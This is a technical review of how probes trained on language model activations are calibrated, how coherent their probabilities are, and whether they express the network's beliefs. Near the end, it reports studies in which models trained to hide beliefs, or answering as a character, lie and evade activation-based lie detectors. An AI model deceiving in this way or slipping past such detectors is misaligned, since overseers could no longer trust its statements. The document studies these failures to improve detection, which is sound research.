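A researcher with some labelled examples to spare can correct a probe after training. *Platt scaling* puts the weighted sum z through a second logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(Az + B)),

and chooses A and B to minimise the logarithmic penalty on held-out examples. If A is below 1, all outputs become less extreme. With A = 0.3 and B = 0, for example, an output of 0.99 becomes 0.80. B moves all the sums up or down by the same amount, which corrects a probe that says "yes" too readily. The ranking stays the same as long as A is positive. Temperature scaling is the special case in which B is 0.

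*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the held-out examples by score and fits the non-decreasing step function with the least squared error on their labels. Each label starts as its own step. Whenever a step is lower than the one before it, the procedure merges the two and sets the merged step to the average of their labels. Labels of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

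In that example, the two highest scores now map to a probability of exactly 1, based on only two labels. Isotonic regression does this whenever the highest scores all have positive labels, so it can introduce the miscalibration it is meant to remove. Platt scaling fits at most two parameters, so it cannot follow a run of positive labels as closely.

Mishra and colleagues fitted both corrections on 100 held-out statements and tested them on another 100:

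| Style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

They suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted the small sample. But it did about as well as Platt scaling on textbook statements, where the sample was just as small. They don't make clear whether they refitted the corrections for each style or used the textbook ones throughout. They probably used the textbook ones, because an isotonic correction fitted on 100 patient-style statements should not be off by 0.32 on 100 more of the same kind, whereas one fitted on textbook statements easily could be.

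In one worked case, Platt scaling corrected raw scores of 1.000 and 0.003 to 0.795 and 0.249. If the correction acted on the weighted sums, it must have divided the distance between them by at least five.

### How much of the remaining error is noise?

Even a perfectly calibrated probe has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If ten inputs get an output of 0.45, the share with positive labels will miss 0.45 by 0.13 on average, just as ten tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly five heads. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these misses add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated probe, the expected total is about

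0.8 × Σ (n_b / n) √(p_b(1 − p_b) / n_b),

where n_b is the number of inputs in bin b and p_b their average output.

With 100 test items spread evenly over ten bins, the noise floor is about 0.10. The medical probes' outputs were less spread out after Platt scaling. If they ran from 0.25 to 0.80, as in the worked case, they would fill six bins and the noise floor would be about 0.09. If nearly all were at the two ends of that range, it would be about 0.05. The true figures are probably a little lower, because the statements come in pairs and exactly one in each pair is correct.

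The textbook results of 0.086 and 0.094 are therefore about what a perfectly calibrated probe would get. Mishra and colleagues use 0.05 as the conventional limit for good calibration and report that only one of 16 combinations of model and style met it after Platt scaling. With 100 test items, a perfect probe could easily miss that limit too. If outputs were evenly spread, it would take about 400 items to lower the noise floor to 0.05 and about 10,000 to lower it to 0.01.

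Most of the average ECE of 0.135 is real error, and it comes mainly from the three styles that were missing from the training data. Averaging over 16 combinations makes the figure steadier but doesn't remove the noise floor, since an ECE can't be negative. However, noise and real error don't simply add up. With a floor of 0.09, a real gap of 0.12 in every bin would produce a measured ECE of about 0.135, so noise would account for only 0.015 of it. If the real error were confined to half of the bins, noise would account for about 0.05.

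### Confidence on unfamiliar text

A probe trained only on textbook prose has less evidence about clinical shorthand, so its outputs on shorthand should move towards the base rate. The medical probes' outputs did not. The change of style pushed the probes for two of the four models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, strongly in opposite directions. Of 200 clinical notes, 100 were correct, but the Gemma 3 probe classified only 15 as correct and the Qwen 2.5 probe classified 158 as correct. (Both counts follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores.)

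The ranking held up much better, with AUROC falling by an average of 0.095 in the other styles. But the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect statements for the Llama model was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual prose. An operator who set a threshold on textbook statements would get very different error rates on the other styles. Platt scaling can't prevent this unless it is refitted for each style, because the right value of B differs between them.

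Changing the exam worsened the ranking more. The AUROC fell by 0.12 on one other collection of medical questions and by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, on a second. Mishra and colleagues report no ECE for these collections, but it must be high if the outputs stayed extreme. A probe that outputs only values near 0 and 1 and is right 55% of the time has an ECE of about 0.45. A new probe trained on the second collection reached an AUROC of 0.77, so the model's activations did contain information useful for the ranking.

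Kale measured calibration across datasets directly. Probes given only the question and trained on 500 examples had an average ECE of 0.225 on the same dataset and 0.306 on a different dataset in the same subject. With soft labels, the averages were lower, at 0.186 and 0.273, but rose by about as much between datasets. When the probes were tested on a different subject, such as mathematics after training on factual questions, soft labels had no consistent advantage.

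Radharapu and colleagues' probes can also be under-confident. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons absent from the training data, their ECE for the six standard judges was between 0.05 and 0.14, mostly better than the alternatives. On RewardBench, which is easier, it was between 0.07 and 0.19, and the judges' stated confidence was better calibrated for all six. One judge was right on 84% of RewardBench, but its probe had an ECE of 0.19. If the probe was under-confident throughout, its average output was about 0.65, which is close to the judge's accuracy of roughly 60% on the training tasks, so the probe's outputs seem to reflect the base rate in its training data.

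The researchers argue that caution is desirable in medicine, law or finance, where false confidence is harmful. That is a reason to prefer under-confidence to over-confidence, but the probe's caution did not come from detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the new test had been harder than the training tasks, the same behaviour would have made the probe over-confident.

### The most confident mistakes

Mishra and colleagues read the Llama probe's most confident errors, eight in each style. In 14 of the 32, the probe rated as true an answer that was plausible but wrong for the case. In one case, it gave a probability of 1.000 to a statement that a patient's immune system was attacking the cartilage. That would fit rheumatoid arthritis, but the patient had osteoarthritis. Such errors were most common in patients' language and casual prose.

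In another 11, the probe was confidently wrong about both answers to the same question. For example, it gave the wrong answer to a question about p-values a probability of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. In the remaining seven, it gave a low probability to a correct statement containing "not". One such statement, which said that the drug bromocriptine was not the likely cause of a patient's symptoms, got 0.000.

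Platt scaling makes these outputs less extreme but leaves them on the wrong side of 0.5. It also applies the same correction to every score of 1.000, whether the score rests on medical content or on something else. There is some evidence that the probes used something else here. The rewritten correct answers tended to be longer than the wrong ones, so in some styles a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of up to 0.77. On the exam's original answers, where word count was almost useless, the probes' AUROC was 0.65 instead of 0.78. Length doesn't explain all of the signal, but the drop means that length, or something else about the rewriting, could explain part of it. Mishra and colleagues go further, concluding from the 0.65 that length does not explain the signal.

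### What happens with few labels

Kale's experiments with different amounts of training data come closest to a test of evidence-sensitivity on language models. Averaged over the five models and three subjects, the ECE was as follows:

| Probe | 25 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the question | 0.303 | 0.225 |
| Sees the question and the answer | 0.245 | 0.167 |

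With 25 labels, the probes' outputs must have been much too extreme for the evidence they had. A probe that was sensitive to evidence would have a low ECE from the start, rather than becoming better calibrated as it learned. With 25 labels its outputs would stay close to the base rate, and with more labels it would separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply, so its resolution would improve while its calibration stayed good. Ignoring the activations and always outputting the share of positives among the 25 labels would typically miss the true base rate by about 0.08, giving an ECE close to that. The real probes' ECE was three or four times as high.

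A Bayesian probe should have its largest advantage when labels are scarce, but the main Bayesian results on language models come from a setting with many labels. Dakhmouche and colleagues trained their layer-by-layer Bayesian models on 99,842 multiple-choice questions, about 24 for each entry in a Llama activation, to predict whether the language model would answer correctly. On about 14,000 test questions, the best Bayesian version had an AUROC of 0.812 for Llama and 0.829 for Qwen, compared with 0.811 and 0.829 for a sparse regression on the raw activations. With so many labels the prior hardly matters, so the near-tie is unsurprising and doesn't show how the methods would compare with only 25 labels.

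The same work gives another reason to be careful about claims that probes beat the model's own answers. The probability Llama gave to its chosen answer had an AUROC of 0.809, almost as high as any probe's, but for Qwen the figure was only 0.650.

### Calibrated but uninformative

On the medical statements, half of which are correct, a probe that always output 0.5 would have a lower ECE than any of the recalibrated ones. On JudgeBench, the judges' probes had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.71. The probe for the smallest Llama judge, which was right 55% of the time, had an AUROC of 0.52 and an ECE of 0.12, so a constant output of 0.55 would have been better calibrated and lost almost no information.

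Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic to ECE because it needs no bins. It is computed by sorting the inputs by the probe's output, keeping a running total of the differences between label and output, and taking the distance between the total's highest and lowest points. They also give more weight to high outputs, since an operator is likely to act on those without a second check. But a probe that always outputs the base rate still gets a nearly perfect score, as it does on ECE. The Brier score does not have this weakness, and reporting AUROC alongside ECE is a rougher way to guard against it.

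### Preferences as the nearest thing to a fuzzy concept

Almost all these measurements use labels that are simply true or false, such as whether a medical statement is correct or whether a machine wrote a text. With such labels, an output of 0.6 can only reflect uncertainty about the label given the activation, so these studies test calibration but provide little evidence about concepts with fuzzy boundaries, like "fruit". Quaremba and colleagues did study an intermediate case, human writing edited by a machine, and found that their probes' scores rose with the amount of editing. But how much of a text is machine-written is different from how many readers would call it machine-written, and they did not test whether the scores matched any probability.

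The judges' preference tasks are the closest to a fuzzy concept. Each item is a pair of chatbot responses and one person's choice between them, and the probe predicts whether the judge's verdict will match that choice. People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so many labels would have been different if someone else had voted. For the six standard judges, the probes' ECE was between 0.04 and 0.09, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for the judges' stated confidence. For the two Qwen judges, taking the majority of ten verdicts did slightly better than the probe but used ten times the compute. GPT-OSS was an exception, with an ECE of 0.17 even for the probe.

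Ordinary ECE is a fair test when one randomly chosen voter labels each pair, and the noise floor is low with thousands of items. These are therefore decent results on labels that are probably fuzzy, but they don't show whether the probes can identify the pairs that divide people. The standard judges agreed with the human choice only 58% to 67% of the time, so outputs that stayed close to that average would also have a low ECE. As with the X-rays of broken bones, an output of 0.65 could mean that people are divided over each pair or that the probe cannot tell clear cases apart. A second person's vote on each pair would show which explanation is right.

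## Whether probe probabilities are coherent, and whose beliefs they are

Coherent probabilities for a statement, its negation and its combinations with other statements must satisfy the axioms of probability, whether or not the statements are true. Researchers can therefore test whether a probe's outputs are coherent without knowing any ground-truth probabilities.

### Statements, negations and conjunctions

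For two statements A and B, coherence requires that

P(A) + P(not A) = 1,

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

If A has a probability of 0.7 and B has 0.8, any probability from 0.5 to 0.7 for "A and B" is coherent.

A probe that gives p to "true" automatically gives 1 − p to "false" for the same input. To test whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, we have to run "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia" through the network separately and probe both activations. A linear probe with a logistic output passes this test only if the two weighted sums are exact opposites, such as 1.4 and −1.4.

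The betting argument for coherence also applies to conjunctions. Suppose a probe gives 0.50 to "this drug treats insomnia" and 0.60 to "this drug treats insomnia and anxiety". Someone who accepts these as prices for tickets that pay 1 if the statement is true will sell the first ticket for 0.50 and buy the second for 0.60, at a net cost of 0.10. This trader loses money whatever the drug does. If it treats both conditions, the payouts cancel, and if it doesn't treat insomnia, neither ticket pays, so the loss is 0.10 in both cases. If it treats only insomnia, the trader must also pay out 1 on the first ticket, for a total loss of 1.10.

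Probes do not bet, and an operator can refuse a pair of bets that together guarantee a loss. But an operator who accepts every statement with a score above 0.55 would still accept that the drug treats insomnia and anxiety without accepting that it treats insomnia, because only the first statement scores above 0.55.

Incoherent outputs are also less accurate than they could be. If a probe gives 0.6 to both a statement and its negation, the two squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever of the two is true. Giving 0.5 to both would lower the total to 0.50. When the two outputs sum to more than 1, subtracting half the excess from each always reduces the total squared error.

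### Coherent but wrong, calibrated but incoherent

Coherence is weak evidence of accuracy. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, give the example of someone who gives a fair coin a 0.1 chance of heads and a 0.9 chance of tails. These probabilities are coherent, but each is off by 0.4.

Calibrated probabilities can also be incoherent. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to half of a set of statements, of which 90% are true, and 0.1 to the other half, of which 10% are true. It can't distinguish true negations of these statements from false ones, so it gives every negation 0.5, and half of the negations are true. The probe is perfectly calibrated on the statements, on the negations and on the two together. But the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, and here they sum to either 1.4 or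 0.6. These sums average exactly 1, so a researcher has to measure how far each pair's sum is from 1.

Language models' own stated or sampled probabilities often have this kind of problem. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two models on 480 pairs of a claim and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1. For Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities instead of text, the sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.293 with probabilities taken from the first word of its answer, and 0.122 with stated probabilities.

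Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence by how often the answers agreed. In 31% of cases, the model was more confident about a two-step question than about its second step alone with the first answer supplied, although the second step has to be at least as easy. Stated confidence showed the same inconsistency in only 4.9% of cases, but mostly because nearly every stated probability was close to 1, and probabilities that extreme leave little room for incoherence.

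Matta and colleagues point out that a violation of coherence could mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the method doesn't measure them faithfully. With probes, the assumption of faithful measurement is usually the weaker one.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA 30b, an early Meta language model. The probes were small four-layer networks, not linear classifiers. They trained the probes on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on statements about a subject the probes had not seen. They then tested the probes on negated statements, about half of which were true.

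| Subject of test | Accuracy on ordinary statements | On negated statements | On negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers. The further training included the un-negated versions of the test statements and several hundred negations on the other subject.

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probes often responded to "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" much as they did to "the earth orbits the sun". If a probe's errors on ordinary statements were independent of whether it reversed its answer for the negation, these figures would mean that it classified a statement and its negation as both true or both false about 70% of the time, even though it looks quite accurate on ordinary statements.

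Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that builds coherence into training. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses no truth labels. For each statement with output p₊ and its negation with output p₋, it minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)².

The first term penalises incoherence, and the second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The probes reached a very low penalty but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, they gave un-negated statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which was enough to make the probabilities in nearly every pair sum to 1.

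The second term also rewards extreme predictions. A coherent pair of 0.6 and 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.16, while a pair of 0.99 and 0.01 gets 0.0001, regardless of the evidence. So even when this method correctly separates true statements from false ones, its outputs can't serve as degrees of belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no coherence test could pick out truth by itself. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also sum to 1, as they do for any other property. Checking more of the probability axioms rules out some of these properties, but many remain.

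### Four standards for a belief

How could anyone establish that an internal state is a belief? With people, economists offer bets, or pay for forecasts under a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking inside the model instead, and list four standards that an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

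- Accuracy: it tracks the truth, at least where the model is in a position to know it.
- Coherence: its values for related statements fit together.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

The probes that detected "not" were coherent but not accurate. A probe can also be accurate on one subject but fail on another, or read information that the network never uses.

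Later work is more optimistic about several of the standards. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addresses the failure on negations with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. It reports that truth varies along more than one direction in the activations. One direction separates true from false statements in general, while another does so with opposite signs for ordinary and negated statements. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can't distinguish these two directions. If it gives the second twice the weight of the first, a true ordinary statement might score 1 + 2 = 3 and a true negated one 1 − 2 = −1. This would explain accuracies below 50% on negated statements, and suggests training on both kinds of statement as the remedy.

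Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested linear probes against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only "moderate", even after they recalibrated the probes. The negation failure of 2023 is therefore not a permanent limit on truth probes, but coherence still has the weakest support of the four standards.

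### When the method imposes the axioms

Zhu and colleagues went further than contrast-consistent search by testing the result against known probabilities. They wrote 1,728 questions about dice and paired each with its complement. For example, they paired the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die with the probability of rolling any other number. They tested on a further 480 pairs with different numbers of rolls and sides.

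For each question, the researchers took the last activation of Google's Gemma-2-9b model. They trained one small network to compress it to ten numbers and another to rebuild the activation from them. In alternate rounds of training, they reversed the sign of the first number and required the second network to produce the activation for the complementary question. The first number therefore came to represent whatever reverses between an event and its complement. The researchers interpreted it as log odds, because reversing the sign of log odds turns a probability p into 1 − p. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's stated ones.

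| Method, on the test set | Average gap between the pair's sum and 1 | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model states | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated probability divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered, without the sign-reversal rounds | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
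| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones, but no more accurate. Their error was slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. Simple division was as coherent as the recovery method and didn't require access to activations.

An even simpler correction, subtracting half the excess from each stated probability, would probably have beaten every method in the table. It must lower the squared error, by a quarter of the average squared gap. The published confidence interval for the gap implies that this average is about 0.057, so the error would fall from 0.093 to about 0.078. Averaging the model's two answers to each pair of questions was therefore a better use of the axioms in this experiment.

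The linear probe clearly overfitted. It fitted the training set almost perfectly, which is easy when each activation has 3,584 entries and there are 3,456 training questions, counting complements. On new dice it did worse than a probe that always outputs 0.5, whose squared error can't exceed 0.25.

The recovered coherence does not by itself show that the network's probabilities are rational. It disappeared without the sign-reversal rounds, so it came from the training method. The result is still somewhat informative, because the method processes each new question separately and could have failed on the test set. It shows that the activations for an event and its complement differ in a regular way. But the probes that detected "not" also found a regular difference, and only the correlation of 0.73 shows that the difference here is related to probability.

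Stronger evidence would come from rules that the training did not impose. For example, the sum of eight rolls can't be more likely to exceed 15 than to exceed 14, and the probabilities of all the possible sums must add up to 1. If the recovered numbers satisfied rules like these without training for them, it would be much harder to attribute their coherence entirely to the method. The source of the coherence doesn't matter to someone who only wants usable numbers.

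### Probes with a third answer

A probe with only the classes "true" and "false" has to place every statement between them, including statements about things the network has never encountered. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third class, "neither". By its definition, a statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it a probability above some threshold, false if the probability of its negation is above a threshold, and neither if both probabilities fall short.

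Their probe, sAwMIL, consists of three linear classifiers, one for each class, that search all the words of a statement for the informative ones. A final step turns the three scores into probabilities that sum to 1. They tested it on 16 models with statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. They also invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," to get statements that no model could have learned about.

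Ordinary two-class probes often confidently labelled such statements true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain. The three-class probe did better, including on subjects it had not seen in training. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so the two do not lie on a single scale. With three classes, a probe can be coherent even if its support for a statement and for its negation does not sum to 1, because part of the total can go to "neither".

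However, the third class mixes several kinds of case. With thresholds of 0.8, "this fair coin will land heads" counts as neither, even for a model that has all the relevant information about the coin. So does a statement about a coin that the model has no information about. The definition therefore puts the two observers of the coin in the same class, although the third class was meant to represent a lack of knowledge.

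The invented names don't separate the possibilities either, since Staakess has both no evidence and no city behind it. Three other examples would come closer:

| Statement | What is missing | After adding relevant facts to the prompt | After asking more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bissau is in Congo", for a network that has never met the name | Evidence | The output should move to "false" | Anyone with a map says "false" |
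| "An olive is a fruit" | A sharp boundary | Little should change, since the network already has the facts | The share saying "true" settles near 60% |
| "The king of France is bald" | A king for it to be about | Little should change | Many may say that neither answer fits |

Philosophers still dispute whether the last statement, a standard example, is false or has no truth value. If the score for "neither" is high for Bissau but low for the olive and the king, it mainly measures unfamiliarity. If it is high for all three, a single score can't distinguish them, though the prompt and the extra labels still can. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need checking against natural examples of unknown, ambiguous and context-dependent facts.

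### Beliefs alongside other beliefs

Dies and colleagues use the same three-class probe and datasets to measure how stable a belief is given the model's other beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable. For each statement P that the probe classifies as true, they take every other statement x that it does not classify as false. The *graded stability* of P is the share of these x for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold.

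The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classifies as true, so it can be as low as one third. Another probe estimates the conditional probability from the network's activations on the sentence "Given x, P".

Raw scores would not work for this, so they set aside 20% of the statements for recalibration. This set shares no city, drug or word with the training or test sets. On it they fitted a multi-class logistic regression that maps the three scores to three probabilities, much as Platt scaling does for a single score.

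Their coherence test uses the probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" for P, for x and for the conditional "Given x, P". These nine numbers are coherent if a single joint distribution over P and x could produce them all. The conditional therefore can't have a higher probability of "true" than P does. For example, the probabilities are incoherent if P gets 0.90 and the conditional gets 0.91.

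At most 0.21% of pairs passed exactly for any model and subject, but the failures were mostly small. To make a typical pair coherent, the nine probabilities had to move by a root-mean-square average of 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words.

These distances are hard to interpret without a comparison. Extreme outputs, like extreme stated confidence, leave little room for incoherence, and the clear-cut facts about cities should produce the most extreme outputs. The training labels also affect how coherent the outputs are. Dies and colleagues label each conditional with a truth table. If x is true or neither, "Given x, P" gets the same label as P, and if x is false, it gets "neither". These labels satisfy all the coherence conditions, so a probe that reproduced them perfectly would be coherent even if the network's own beliefs were not.

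The truth table also makes stability harder to interpret. It labels a true P "true" after any x that is true or unknown, even if x is unrelated to P. A drop in the conditional probability may reflect a real conflict inside the network, or the probe may just be less accurate when P is part of a longer sentence.

Some evidence suggests that stability matters for how a model behaves, as well as for how well a probe reads it. When a user repeatedly challenged a model's initial answer, the probability of that answer moved more, up or down, for less stable statements than for more stable ones with similar probabilities. The average difference was in this direction in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only 11 of those 30.

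Dies and colleagues caution that recalibrating the outputs does not turn them into the model's own degrees of belief. They also warn that the size of a stability score depends on the probe and on the method used to estimate conditional probability, while the ranking of statements is more reproducible.

### Whose evidence does the number express?

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle predicts a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions and may be accurate, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, and he does not act on them.

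The comparison applies especially to recalibrated probes. Platt scaling adjusts a probe's scores to match the labels, so if the network were systematically overconfident, the correction would remove the overconfidence that a researcher studying its beliefs wants to find. The recalibrated probability can therefore match human labels closely without resembling anything in the network.

It would go too far to conclude that a probe expresses only its trainer's evidence. The trainer usually has no label for the new input and depends on the activation for any information about it. What a probe estimates is how probable a positive label is, given this activation and the trainer's examples. The network supplies the information about the input, and the labels determine how to translate it into a probability. Whether the result also describes a belief of the network is a further question, which four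 kinds of experiment could help to answer:

| What the researcher does | If the output follows the network | If it follows the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the network new evidence in the prompt, and keeps the probe fixed | Output changes as the evidence warrants | Output stays with the old labels |
| Retrains the probe on labels from people with different beliefs, and keeps the network fixed | Output stays much the same | Output changes with the labels |
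| Tests statements on which the network and the labellers are known to disagree | Output agrees with the network | Output agrees with the labellers |
| Shifts activations along the probe's direction | The network's answers change accordingly | The network's answers need not change |

An output could respond to both the prompt and the labels, and most probably do. The experiments then show how much each contributes.

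*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) is a favourable case for attributing probe probabilities to the network. Its data were sequences of symbols produced by 40 artificial processes with hidden states. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far, so the correct belief depends on evidence in the network's prompt and not on anyone's opinion. Linear probes fitted to 1,000 positions in a sequence predicted these probabilities from the activations at the other 4,000 much better than they predicted shuffled or random probabilities.

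The study also tested a simpler explanation, that the network tracks only which symbol comes next. Across the 40 processes, probes found more extra information where theory predicts more. In one process, no linear probe can distinguish the two explanations, so the predicted difference is zero. This is good evidence that activations can encode a Bayesian belief, though a good fit doesn't show that the network uses it.

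Probes have done less well in experiments where the network and the labels disagree. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and tested whether lie detectors could identify when the models stated the opposite. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning stayed accurate, partly because the models had been selected for beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

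When a model plays a role, it is unclear what a probe's correct answer is. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters, such as a conspiracy theorist, who reject established facts, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. This is a failure if the probe is meant to check facts. But a probe that consistently followed the character's beliefs would still measure something about the network's current state, even if it is not what the trainer labelled.

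Shifting activations gives more direct evidence that a network uses the direction a probe finds. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad moved activations along each probe's "true" direction just before the end of a statement, and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The difference, in units of the remaining variation, was 0.44 for their probe, 0.41 for the two-direction method from *Truth is Universal*, and 0.16 for a simple probe based on the difference between class averages. The two-direction method generalised less well in their tests, so a direction can affect what a network outputs without reliably indicating truth. Such an effect also doesn't show that the network treats a probe output of 0.7 as a probability of 0.7.

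To test whether a probe's output is the network's own belief, researchers would need to compare it with the network's choices. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that methods that look only inside a network are too fragile to identify beliefs, and want to ground them in behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) collected 16 responses per case from each model, including probabilities, decisions and bets, and inferred one degree of belief from some of them. For the most capable models, this number predicted the other responses well. If the output of a probe that wasn't trained on the model's choices matched this number, the case for calling the output the network's own belief would be much stronger.

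Even then, researchers would have to say which belief they mean. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the underlying model, one conversation with it, and the character it plays in that conversation. They also found that a model's inferred belief changes considerably as it reasons about a case. Probe readings taken before and after the reasoning in the same conversation could therefore differ and both be right.
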